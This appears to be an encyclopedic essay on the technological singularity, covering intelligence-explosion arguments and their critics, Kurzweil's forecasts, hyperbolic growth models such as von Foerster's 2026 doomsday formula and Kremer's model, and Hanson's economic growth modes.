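Hanson argued in the 1998 exchange with Vinge that people who expect a runaway overlook how soon the easy improvements run out. They imagine an engineer redesigning itself to be 1% smarter, and assume that the next 1% will be no harder to find. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so extra years of study eventually add less to a student's abilities. Factory workers become more productive with practice, but usually at a slowing rate. Average intelligence test scores rose greatly over the twentieth century, but did not rise faster over time. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades, yet progress in computer chips had not accelerated.

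The chip engineers come closest to Good's process because they used computers to design better computers. But the computers only helped with part of the job, and the rest still moved at human speed, so the example doesn't show what would happen if machines did all of it. Hanson also pointed out that a single improvement in intelligence makes many kinds of work cheaper, which raises output once but doesn't by itself make it grow faster from then on. This is a good objection to expecting an explosion from the mere existence of a superhuman machine, but Good's argument relied on continued improvements.

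Max More accepted that machines would reach human-level intelligence but doubted that they would then leap beyond it. He observed that humans already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists have not used it to make people much smarter. He also argued that while a single machine might think much faster than a person, a community of people can achieve the same thing by dividing up a problem. Solomonoff had already given a reason to doubt this. Scientists share their ideas through speech and writing, whereas the parts of one large machine could rapidly access everything in the others. Solomonoff expected a machine with n times the capacity to do much more than n times as much science.

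More's other objection was that the effects would be gradual even if superintelligence arrived suddenly. A fast mind would still need money and human cooperation, and it would have to run experiments and wait for the results. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. He therefore predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". This objection mostly concerns the outcome, because Good's definition would still apply if intelligence exploded inside a data centre while factories and governments changed slowly. It becomes an objection to the process itself if better machines require new factories or long experiments.

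### Thorstad's critique

The philosopher David Thorstad develops several of these objections in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he rejects the claim that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude above the average person's. He considers this so unlikely at the outset that its supporters need unusually good evidence for it.

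He compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back. The first fish are easy to catch, and the ones that remain are warier and live deeper. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of components on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but only because the industry spent vastly more on research. The productivity of that research fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level.

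These chip figures are weaker evidence against a runaway than they appear. The period contains about 21 doublings of chip power, so if research became eighteen times harder over that time, each doubling needed only about 14% more research than the one before. A feedback loop would have overcome this if each doubling of chip power had added more than 14% to the research done. A loop in which research doubled along with chip power would have done so easily.

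Thorstad has two reasons to doubt that machines would meet even that condition. The first is that ability seems to grow slowly relative to computing power. He cites a 2022 survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. The best chips had about 33 million times as many components in 2022 as in 1972, and few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. If research ability also rose by a fixed amount with each doubling of computing power, each gain would be a smaller percentage of the total than the last. The percentage would eventually fall below 14%, and growth would slow.

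But the finding depends partly on the scale of measurement. On the Elo scale, each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so when a rating rises linearly, the odds grow exponentially. Weather prediction is subject to the limit that Maxwell identified, even for a superintelligence. Neither Elo ratings nor measures of weather prediction show how much research a machine can do.

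Thorstad's second reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. Building chip factories, mining materials and generating electricity could each be the slow tenth. This argument doesn't depend on how anyone measures intelligence, and it makes More's remark about waiting for experiments precise.

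Thorstad also attacks Chalmers's case for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had argued that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it cannot show that returns stay high through many generations. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Chalmers could avoid that problem by speaking only of design ability, but then the machines Turing designed would need some design ability too, and it isn't obvious that they had any.

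Thorstad's objections to Chalmers show that one historical comparison can't support a general law. He does not claim to have shown that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible. Finding out whether one would occur would require estimating the returns to the kind of research the machines would be doing.

### Estimates for AI software

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider AI systems that automate AI research and improve the software of later systems. These systems would use only existing chips, so chip factories would not be a bottleneck. From evidence on how much AI algorithms have improved with research effort, they conclude that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

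Eth and Davidson examine two other bottlenecks. Training an AI system from scratch takes months, and testing new algorithms often takes a great deal of computing power. An automated researcher that had a thousand ideas a day would still have to wait for a computer to try them. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient too. If that continued, the slow part would speed up along with the rest, and Thorstad's limit of ten would not apply. They describe these efficiency gains as possible workarounds and don't claim that the bottlenecks will disappear.

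A second Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulates the same loop. Computing power for experiments stays constant, and research labour is proportional to the quality of the software, because the software now does the research. One parameter is how much faster progress becomes when automation begins. Another is the return to further research, which determines whether progress then speeds up or slows down. A large initial jump can therefore be followed by a slowdown, much as Hanson expected from a single improvement in intelligence.

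Both papers draw heavily on the same estimates of the returns, which Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, so they are not independent evidence. Thorstad's complaint about the Turing example also applies to them in a milder form. They rely on a record of many improvements instead of one, but people directed the research behind that record, and the returns might fall as software approached the best that existing chips can run. The simulation also includes the distance to that limit. If it is short, even returns high enough for a runaway would produce only a brief burst of progress, closer to More's surge than to Good's explosion.

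## Accelerating change, and growth that reaches infinity on a date

Good's explosion begins when people build an ultraintelligent machine, whereas Ray Kurzweil traces the acceleration behind his singularity back to the origin of life. He uses that acceleration to forecast when the singularity will occur. *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, defines the singularity as a future period in which technology advances so fast, and with such far-reaching effects, that it permanently transforms human life.

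### Kurzweil's law and his dates

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil argues that progress is exponential because each stage of evolution supplies more capable methods for creating the next. DNA made human brains possible, humans invented technology, and they now use it to design better technology. When a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also invest more in it, so the growth rate itself rises. Any one method eventually reaches its limits, but Kurzweil expects another to take over, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes.

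He estimated in 2005 that the rate of innovation doubles every decade. The twenty-first century would then bring about 20,000 years of progress at the speed of the year 2000, or a thousand times as much as the twentieth. The ratio is right, since ten doublings multiply the rate by 1,024. But the 20,000 figure assumes that progress runs throughout each decade at the speed it reaches at the decade's end. Smooth doubling gives about 14,800. There is also no agreed way to measure a "year of progress".

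Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that people could not tell its written conversation from a human's. He set the singularity at 2045. In the questions and answers that accompany *The Singularity Is Near*, he says that the machine intelligence created that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

Kurzweil's date of 2045 rests mainly on the price of hardware, as AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* points out. Kurzweil allows 10¹⁶ calculations per second for one brain and 10²⁶ for ten billion brains. Once $1,000 buys 10²⁶, a trillion dollars buys a billion times the capacity of the human race. The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), gives a formula for computing power per $1,000 that reaches 10²⁶ in 2049. By the same formula, a trillion dollars in 2045 buys only about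 24 million times the capacity of the human race. AI Impacts also asks why the singularity should wait for the billionfold mark, when the changes Kurzweil expects in the early 2030s would already be profound and disruptive.

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps both dates but now defines the singularity as the event in which people merge with AI, by connecting their brains to "virtual neurons in the cloud", and gain millions of times their natural computing power. His 2005 account already included the merger but defined the singularity by the pace of change.

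He also reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation, which is a doubling roughly every sixteen months. In 2005 he put the doubling time at about a year and expected it to shrink. The formula in his appendix implies a gain of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023. Computing became much cheaper, but without the extra acceleration the formula includes. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) records that Kurzweil rated his own forecasts 86% accurate in 2010, and that some independent estimates were much lower.

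### Forecasting past the horizon

Kurzweil's confidence in trends puts him at odds with Vinge. He accepts that nobody can predict which company or technical design will succeed, but he thinks that thousands of unpredictable projects add up to a smooth trend. Physicists can similarly predict the pressure and temperature of a gas without being able to predict the path of a single molecule. He therefore forecasts well past 2045, to a civilisation that spreads its intelligence through the universe as fast as physics permits.

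In his essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky pointed out that this approach contradicts the strong forms of both Vinge's idea and Good's. Extending Moore's law to 2099 assumes that people can foresee a world with superhuman minds, and that those minds will not improve computers any faster than human engineers did.

Kurzweil compares the singularity to an event horizon, but he has found it "difficult, although not impossible" to look beyond it. In 2024 he wrote that the word "singularity" captures people's inability to comprehend such a radical change with their present intelligence, though he expects them to become intelligent enough, quickly enough, to adapt. In an interview published by the NZ Herald, he said that "we can't anticipate" what something millions of times more powerful than a brain would do. He is more certain about quantities, such as the price of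 computing, than about what minds will do with that computing. His account therefore leaves room for a prediction horizon, but he does not use one to define or date the singularity.

### Why an exponential curve has no special point

In 2005 Kurzweil placed humanity near the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable, and expected growth to look almost vertical before mid-century. But an exponential curve has no knee. If X(t) = X₀e^(gt), then after any further time s,

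X(t + s) = e^(gs) X(t).

Moving along an exponential curve has the same effect as changing the vertical scale. If something doubles every year, a graph of ten years with the last value at the top stays near the bottom for most of its length and rises steeply in the last three years. A graph of the next ten years, again with the last value at the top, looks identical. The value at the top of the first graph is about a thousandth of the way up the second.

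Kevin Kelly based an objection on this in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, part of his online book The Technium. He argued that an observer at any date sees a nearly vertical rise just ahead, so the singularity is a mirage that moves with the observer. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, conceded that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" but denied that this made the moment arbitrary. He noted that only a few thousand scientists cared when the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, but the network's later growth from 10 million to 80 million changed society, even though the curve had the same shape.

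Kurzweil's reply is sound, but it means that something other than the curve must determine the special point. Lily pads that double every few days reach no special point until they fill the lake, and their growth rate doesn't determine the lake's size. For computers, the equivalent of the lake's size might be the power of a human brain. Kurzweil needs some such threshold to justify a date.

His chart *Countdown to Singularity* would put a singularity near the present whenever it was drawn, so it only seems to avoid the problem. It plots how long ago major events happened, from the origin of life to the personal computer, against the time until the next event. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fall close to a straight line. Suppose, for simplicity, that each gap is half the time left until the present, so that events happen 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and so on. Infinitely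 many events then fall just before the present, whichever year that is. Kelly noted that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn a chart like this that put the singularity around 1800.

Kurzweil replied that the line on such a chart should not be extrapolated, because the chart shows only that change has accelerated. Even that is uncertain. Sandberg warns that people have more information about recent events and tend to find them more dramatic. A list made from memory would therefore show acceleration even if important events had always happened at a steady rate.

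### The growth equation

Some growth curves do contain a special date. The simplest equation that covers both kinds is

X′ = gX^φ,

where X is the size of whatever is growing, X′ is its rate of change, and g and φ are constants. Dividing by X shows that the percentage growth rate is gX^(φ−1). If φ = 1, this rate is always g, and growth is exponential for ever. If φ is above 1, the rate rises as X gets bigger, which makes the growth hyperbolic. The solution is then

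X^(1−φ) = X₀^(1−φ) − g(φ − 1)t.

Since 1 − φ is negative, the left side shrinks towards 0 as X grows. The right side reaches 0 at

t = X₀^(1−φ)/(g(φ − 1)),

and at that moment X is infinite. This is a finite-time singularity. Suppose that X starts at 1 and grows at first by 2% a year, so that g = 0.02. With φ = 1.5 the infinity comes after 1/(0.02 × 0.5) = 100 years, and with φ = 1.1 after 1/(0.02 × 0.1) = 500 years. With φ = 1 it never comes.

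| Years from the start | X when φ = 1 | X when φ = 1.1 | X when φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4 |
| 99 | 7.2 | 9.1 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 7.4 | 9.3 | infinite |
| 400 | about 3,000 | about 9.8 million | |
| 500 | about 22,000 | infinite | |

After a century, the first two columns still differ by only about a quarter. Someone with rough data for those hundred years could easily mistake one for the other, even though only one of the curves becomes infinite.

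For Solomonoff's community of computer scientists, φ = 2 once the community is large. Kurzweil considered exponents above 1 in his appendix but set them aside, because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. He preferred a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. In his equations, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to existing knowledge multiplied by the resources people devote to computing, and those resources grow exponentially and independently of knowledge. Knowledge therefore grows extremely fast but remains finite on every date.

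Sandberg questions the assumption that resources grow independently of technology. If better technology also brought in more resources, Kurzweil's equations would give a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil includes this feedback when he states his law in words, saying that people invest more as technology becomes more cost-effective, but he leaves it out of his equations.

A small change to a growth equation can determine whether growth reaches infinity at a finite time. The equation X′ = X(1 + ln X) gives a double exponential, which stays finite at all times. Squaring the logarithm gives X′ = X(1 + (ln X)²). If X starts at 1, the solution is X = e^(tan t), which reaches infinity at t = π/2. No plausible set of historical data would be enough to distinguish such similar formulas.

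### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

The best-known finite-time singularity concerns the number of people on Earth. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a formula for world population in *Science*. They reasoned that crowding harms most animals because the animals compete, whereas people can communicate and cooperate. A larger human population might therefore protect itself better and grow faster. As Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, relates, they fitted a curve of this kind to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The result was

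N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t the year. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population doubles whenever about half of the remaining time has passed. In terms of the general equation, φ is about 2.

The formula gives an infinite population at t = 2026.87, or Friday, 13 November 2026. The choice of day was a joke, since the published margin of error was five and a half years either way. The three researchers supposed that technology would keep feeding everyone, so their descendants would die of crowding instead of hunger. A heading in Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* used the phrase "squeezed to death".

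Comparing the formula with United Nations estimates gives these results:

| Year | Population from the formula | Actual population | Yearly growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% |

The formula gives a population of about two trillion one month before doomsday, whereas the world had roughly 8.3 billion people when the day came. After that date the formula has no real value, because it raises a negative number to the power 0.99.

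For decades the prediction seemed to hold up. In 1987 Umpleby published a follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms found the population slightly ahead even in 1994. But population growth had peaked in 1968, at 2.1% a year, and has since fallen by half, according to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). The formula required only 1.7% in 1968, so the population was still growing faster than predicted. By 1994 the formula required 3%, about twice the real rate, but the population had not quite lost its earlier lead, so anyone comparing only the totals would have missed the change for a quarter of a century.

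*End of the world in 2026?* attributes the failure to the formula's neglect of finite resources. Limited resources would have stopped the growth eventually, but it slowed while food supplies and average incomes were rising. The better explanation is that people chose to have fewer children. *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1998) describes an early phase of history in which higher incomes lead to faster population growth, so better technology mostly produces more people. In the later phase that demographers call the demographic transition, families become smaller even as people get richer. Population growth stopped accelerating because the acceleration had depended on rising incomes leading to more births.

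To prevent runaway population growth, von Foerster and his colleagues wanted governments to hold the average family to slightly more than two children, perhaps by taxing larger families heavily. The world average has since fallen to about that level, in most countries without compulsion.

### Kremer's explanation of the curve

Von Foerster's team offered only a loose argument for their formula, which could have fit the past by luck. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism based on two assumptions. First, everyone can use the same idea at once, unlike a field or a tool. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a larger population produces more ideas, and all of its members benefit. Second, for most of history, better technology allowed more people to live but left them no richer, because the population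 grew until incomes fell back to subsistence.

In the version that Sandberg gives, L is the population, A the level of technology, and output is proportional to (AL)^(1−α), with α between 0 and 1. The first assumption becomes A′/A = BL, where B is a constant, so technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the population. The second holds output per person constant. This makes L^α proportional to A^(1−α), and so the growth rate of L is (1 − α)/α times that of A. Putting the two together,

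L′ = [B(1 − α)/α] L².

This is the growth equation with φ = 2. Its solution has the form L = C/(T − t), which is almost exactly von Foerster's formula.

Kremer found that over most of history, the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. He also compared societies that had no contact with one another and found that those that started with more people had faster technological change and population growth, as his model predicts. This is better evidence than another curve that fits world population well, because it tests whether larger populations cause faster technological change.

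The fit is looser over shorter periods. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) reproduces Kremer's population series, which rises from 50 million in 1000 BC to 170 million in AD 1, or about 0.12% a year. Between 200 and 600 it rises only from 190 to 200 million, about a tenth as fast, although there were far more people to have ideas. Von Foerster's formula gives about 120 million for the year 400, compared with 190 million in Kremer's series. Such early figures are partly guesswork. In a passage Roodman quotes, the compilers of one widely used set joked that they had "not often" pulled numbers out of the sky.

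### From people to output

The demographic transition broke Kremer's loop for population, but a similar loop might operate through the whole economy. Roodman therefore studied gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His series rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC (four million people at a subsistence income of $400 each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019.

David Roodman added random shocks to the growth equation, hoping to make it possible but not inevitable that economic output would reach infinity, but it remained almost certain. In simulations starting from 2019, the median date for reaching infinity was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. In simulations starting from 10,000 BC, the median was 1527.

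Roodman also tested the model by fitting it to the data up to one date and checking the next figure. In 1820, 1870 and 1913, output was higher than in at least nine-tenths of the simulations. Since 1990, it has been lower than the model predicted. Growth during the industrial revolution was therefore too fast for a single smooth law with random shocks, and recent growth has been too slow. Hanson instead describes growth as a series of separate exponential eras. The date of 2047 is close to Kurzweil's 2045, but this doesn't confirm either date, because 2047 comes from world output, 2045 comes from the price of computers, and the same kind of curve fitted to population gave 2026.

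In Roodman's example of the acceleration, an economy starts with one unit each of workers, equipment, skills and technology. It produces one unit of output in a generation, and investing that output adds one unit to each. Doubling the workers, equipment and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation adds 4 units to each of the original 2, making 6, and output rises to 36. A generation later there are 42 units of each, and output is 1,764.

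If the same process ran continuously instead of one generation at a time, it would obey X′ = X², and output would become infinite after exactly one generation. The infinity comes from assuming that people invent, share and apply each improvement instantly. Real inventions take time to spread, and Roodman notes that such delays rule out infinity but still allow stupendous growth.

### Machines in the loop

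The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones asked in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) what would happen if machines took over the work that people do in this loop. Unlike children, machines become more numerous when people invest more in them. The economists distinguish two kinds of explosion. In one, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite on every date, as in Kurzweil's double exponential. This happens if machines produce all goods while technology improves at a steady rate. In the other, output becomes infinite on a specific date.

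The second kind can occur if machines also do research. Let A be the stock of ideas and K the stock of machines, and suppose that

A′ = K^β A^φ,

where β measures how much machines contribute to research and φ how much earlier ideas do. If the stock of machines keeps pace with ideas, the two effects add up, and the exponent on A is in effect β + φ. With β = 0.6 and φ = 0.5, it is 1.1. Neither exponent is large enough to cause a finite-time singularity alone, but together they are. Sandberg gives the same condition for a standard growth model with a fixed population. Human beings could still be doing part of the research, so an explosion doesn't require complete automation. But if ideas become harder to find so quickly that φ is negative, no β up to 1 is enough.

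The model also assumes that machines can make up for whatever people do slowly. Aghion and his colleagues point out that bottlenecks like those Thorstad describes may hold back the entire economy. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti develop this idea in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), where automation accelerates growth only gradually, over decades, because output still depends on work that people do. The 2025 Forethought simulation described earlier avoids infinite growth in another way, by limiting how good software can become.

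Davidson (2021) defines explosive growth without reference to infinity, as growth in world output of more than 30% a year, at which the economy doubles in under three years. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, he judges such growth by 2100 to be "plausible but far from certain". In the example with φ = 1.5, growth passes 30% a year about seven years before X reaches infinity, when X can still be measured.

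### What an infinity in a formula shows

No population or economy can be infinite, so a formula that reaches infinity on a certain date must fail before then. Growth can evidently still accelerate for thousands of years without becoming infinite, though some people conclude that hyperbolic growth is impossible. The computer scientist Ed Felten argued in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, written for Princeton's CITP, that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied beneath the article that population growth had risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%.

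Economists have often chosen equations that keep growth exponential. Robert Solow, whose growth model became the standard one, joked that it is one thing for a quantity to exceed any limit eventually and another for it to do so "before Christmas". Sandberg describes a paper that rules out every exponent except φ = 1, because above 1 knowledge becomes infinite in the future, and below 1 it starts from nothing at a definite date in the past. But this argument requires the equation to hold for all time, and no economic model does. The hyperbolic formula must fail by a specific date, but exponential growth also becomes absurd if it lasts long enough. At 2% a year, anything grows by a factor of about 10⁸⁷ in 10,000 years, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

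The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette read such a deadline as a warning. In a passage that both Sandberg and Roodman quote, they write that singularities do not exist in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime", which they compare to a phase transition such as water freezing. They fitted curves with a finite-time singularity to population, output and stock markets, and concluded that the present era would end irreversibly. In their view, new inventions of the familiar kind could not prevent this, because inventions drove the growth.

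This is a reasonable account of what a finite-time singularity might mean, but population fits only part of it. The regime did change, but growth began to slow 58 years before the date in von Foerster's formula, through millions of private decisions about family size. Nothing unusual happened to world population on 13 November 2026. The formula gave a latest possible date for the change, which is much less informative than a forecast of when it would occur.

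Nor does the formula indicate what will replace the growth. Suppose that growth with φ = 2 has a ceiling, M, so that

X′ = gX²(1 − X/M).

As long as X is below a hundredth of M, the growth rate differs by less than 1% from what it would be without a ceiling. Even a long and accurate record of the past might therefore not show whether a ceiling exists, let alone where it is. When Roodman added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, his simulated economy accelerated in much the same way as it had without them, then collapsed. The same history of acceleration is compatible with levelling off, collapse or a jump to a vast but finite size.

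People may still be able to work out which of these will happen by studying the causes of growth. In 1958 demographers at the United Nations projected a population of about 6.3 billion in 2000, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. They reasoned from births and deaths, so their projection didn't depend on the formula, which had not yet been published and would later fail. A growth curve doesn't show that the future beyond a technological singularity is unknowable. That claim needs a separate argument, such as Vinge's about superhuman minds.

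## The singularity as a new stage of history or a turning point in growth

A growth formula that reaches infinity at a finite date shows only that something must change before then. Several writers define the singularity as the start of the new form of organisation that comes next, whether among people or among minds in general. They treat rapid growth as a cause or a symptom of this change.

### New levels of organisation

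Sandberg counts the French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin among these writers. Teilhard's main book, *The Phenomenon of Man*, appeared in 1955, a few months after his death. He held that evolution produces ever more complex beings, and that consciousness grows with complexity. In his view, human thought had formed a new layer around the planet, the noosphere, much as living things had earlier formed the biosphere. A growing population cannot spread out for ever on a closed globe, so people have to deal with one another more and more closely. Teilhard expected their minds to converge on a final state, the Omega Point, in which they would be united but remain distinct persons.

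Teilhard predicted that the crowding of minds on a finite planet would lead to their union. In his 1955 essay, von Neumann started from the same lack of room but predicted a political crisis, and crowded people can fight as well as cooperate. Teilhard was confident of union because he identified Omega with God, who he believed was already drawing evolution forward. Without that belief, his forecast has little support.

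The physicist and computer scientist Valentin Turchin proposed a more exact idea, the metasystem transition, in *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977). He and Cliff Joslyn define it in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Metasystem Transition* as the creation of a larger system, or metasystem, that unites a number of similar systems, such as living cells, and adds a mechanism to control their behaviour and production. In early many-celled organisms, this control did little more than hold the cells together. Later the cells specialised, and a nervous system came to regulate them.

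Each transition creates a new activity, which is the control of the old one. Turchin and Joslyn trace these activities from movement, which is the control of position, through reflexes and learned associations to human thinking, and finally to culture, which is the control of human thinking. Each transition is triggered when separate systems join, or one system changes internally, in a way that allows a new level of control to emerge.

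Many small events meet this definition. Forming an army from conscripts is a metasystem transition, and so was introducing the programming language Fortran, because a translating program then controlled the writing of instructions for the computer. Fortran did not end human affairs as people knew them, so a singularity would have to be a transition that brought much of humanity under the new control. The definition does not indicate when that might happen. Sandberg points out that the transition is undefined without a detailed model of the parts. He also leaves open whether similar circumstances would produce the same form of organisation twice.

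*Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, by the cyberneticist Heylighen, applies Turchin's idea to the internet. People leave their work in a shared medium, such as Wikipedia, where others can improve it without ever meeting them. A better medium speeds up innovation, and some of the innovations improve the medium. Heylighen's trigger is this feedback between technology and society. His outcome is a global superorganism made up of humanity, its technology and most of the surrounding ecosystems, with the internet as its brain. He expects it to have a level of intelligence "that we at present simply cannot imagine". This limit resembles Vinge's wall, but Heylighen doesn't require any single machine to be more intelligent than a person.

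He illustrates the feedback with a model of population, N, and technology, T:

N′ = a(bT − N)N and T′ = cNT,

where a, b and c are constants. Technology sets a ceiling, bT, on the number of people, and more people improve technology faster. If N stays at a fixed share of the ceiling, which the equations allow when that share is a/(a + c), then T′ is proportional to T², and growth is hyperbolic. The model accounts for over 99% of the variation in world population from 500 BC to 1962, after which it fails. Heylighen replies that the feedback now works through healthier and better-educated people instead of more people, and an extrapolation puts the singularity around 2040. But he concedes that "human potential" is difficult to quantify, so the revised model is much harder to test than the one that failed.

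His figures for communication have a similar weakness. He estimates that a letter on horseback carried information at 0.03 bits per second, compared with 3 for the telegraph and billions for modern cables. But a courier with a thousand letters would have carried 30 bits per second, ten times the telegraph's rate.

It is also doubtful whether the internet meets Turchin's definition, which requires a metasystem to control its parts. Heylighen emphasises that Wikipedia's editors need no plan or hierarchy. He could answer that the first multicellular organisms also had very little control over their cells. In that case the transition may have begun, but that would not show that tighter control will follow.

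### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson also divides history into stages, but by how fast the economy grows. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he calls a singularity "an overwhelming departure from prior trends". A rare innovation that affects the whole economy triggers it, and the economy then grows much faster. By this definition, farming and industry each began with a singularity, and the next would be at least the third.

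The numbers come from Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. He took 54 estimates of world output over two million years, most of them compiled by the economic historian Bradford DeLong, and looked for the exponential curves that together came closest to them, measuring the errors on a logarithmic scale. Adding up four exponentials worked well, with an average error of 1.8%, but one of the four corresponded to no obvious period of history. He then combined an older mode, x, with a newer one, y, by the formula

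(x^p + y^p)^(1/p).

When p = 1, this is simple addition. When p is large, the total is close to whichever of x and y is bigger, so the economy switches abruptly from one mode to the other. When p is just above 0, the switch is very slow. With this formula, three modes gave an average error of 1.7%:

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the larger part | Doublings of output it added |
|---|---|---|---|
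| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | over 9.2 |

The change to farming was sharp. Its p was 2.4, and a higher p means a sharper change. Hanson explains this by competition, since hunters and farmers needed the same land. The change to industry was more gradual, with a p of only 0.094. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industry supplied better tools to farmers, so the two grew together.

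The world economy has never doubled every 6.3 years. When Hanson wrote, it was doubling about every 15 years, and his formula treats this as the middle of a slow transition to the faster rate. According to the formula, output should have grown by a factor of about 2.7 between 2000 and 2019. Roodman (2020) notes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that it only doubled. The 6.3-year figure therefore looks too short, or the transition looks even slower than Hanson estimated.

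Farming economies grew about 250 times as fast as hunting economies, and industrial economies about 145 times as fast as farming ones. If the next mode brings a similar jump, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. At the slower of these rates, it would grow almost seven-million-fold in a year. Hanson's earlier message *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998) gave a range of one month to four years for the doubling time. In *IEEE Spectrum* he expected a week to a month, but dividing the observed doubling time of 15 years by the speed-ups of 60 to 250 times that he cites there gives about three weeks to three months.

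The dates are less certain still. If industry lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Another way of counting the doublings gives 2067 or 2075. Hanson also tried his method on the data up to 1900. It gave almost the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but put the transition in 2060 instead of 2020. It also predicted 22-fold growth over the twentieth century, but actual growth was 37-fold.

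This argument rests on two transitions. Hanson sometimes adds a third, the growth of animal brains before humans, but brain size is not output. Two examples are too few to show how much such speed-ups vary or whether there will be another. The doubling time for hunting depends on two population estimates from before 10,000 BC, plus the later series. DeLong (2026), in *WEEK 2*, a page for his economic history course, calls his own long-run figures "extremely rough".

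Roodman questions whether there were separate modes of growth. He finds that on a graph of a single accelerating curve, the agricultural and industrial revolutions "shrink to gentle undulations". In his description of Hanson's model, the growth that led to every later revolution was already under way among our ape-like ancestors and took different lengths of time to become noticeable. Hanson's curves fit better than the simple hyperbola he compared them with, which had an average error of 10%. But Hanson did not compare them with Roodman's later model, which adds random shocks.

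Hanson's other reason to expect another mode doesn't depend on the two past transitions. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so an innovation that replaced human labour would affect the whole economy. He thinks machines would only need to match people at most mental work, because factories could produce them much faster than parents can raise workers. However, this argument doesn't yield a doubling time of two weeks.

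### What foragers and farmers could have predicted

Even if the modes are only rough descriptions, farming and industry changed human life enough that we can use them to test claims about a future break. Roodman remarks in passing that hardly anyone foresaw either revolution. Extrapolating past growth would not have helped people foresee them. If output doubled every 224,000 years, it grew by about 0.015% in a forager's fifty-year lifetime. Someone in 1700 who knew the farming trend exactly would have expected the economy to grow by a quarter by 2000.

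The essay *1960* claims that a Roman with the economic data of the time would have predicted a singularity in the early twenty-first century. But modern scholars reconstructed those data, which do not show steady acceleration. Kremer's population series slows sharply after AD 200, and an observer in 600 might reasonably have concluded that growth was ending.

Foragers could still have correctly predicted that their descendants would need food, raise children and quarrel with their neighbours. But they had no reason to think about rent, taxes or written law, and reasoning from the new technology could have misled them. According to DeLong, people who took up farming became shorter, sicker and more unequal, because better technology increased the population rather than improving lives. A forager who heard that people would learn to grow wheat might have predicted that everyone would be better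 fed.

But a forager's child who grew up in a farming village would have understood it as well as anyone there. The past breaks are therefore like examples of the failure of foresight that von Neumann described. Because the same kind of mind existed before and after them, they are not examples of Vinge's bolder claim that people might live in the new world and never understand it.

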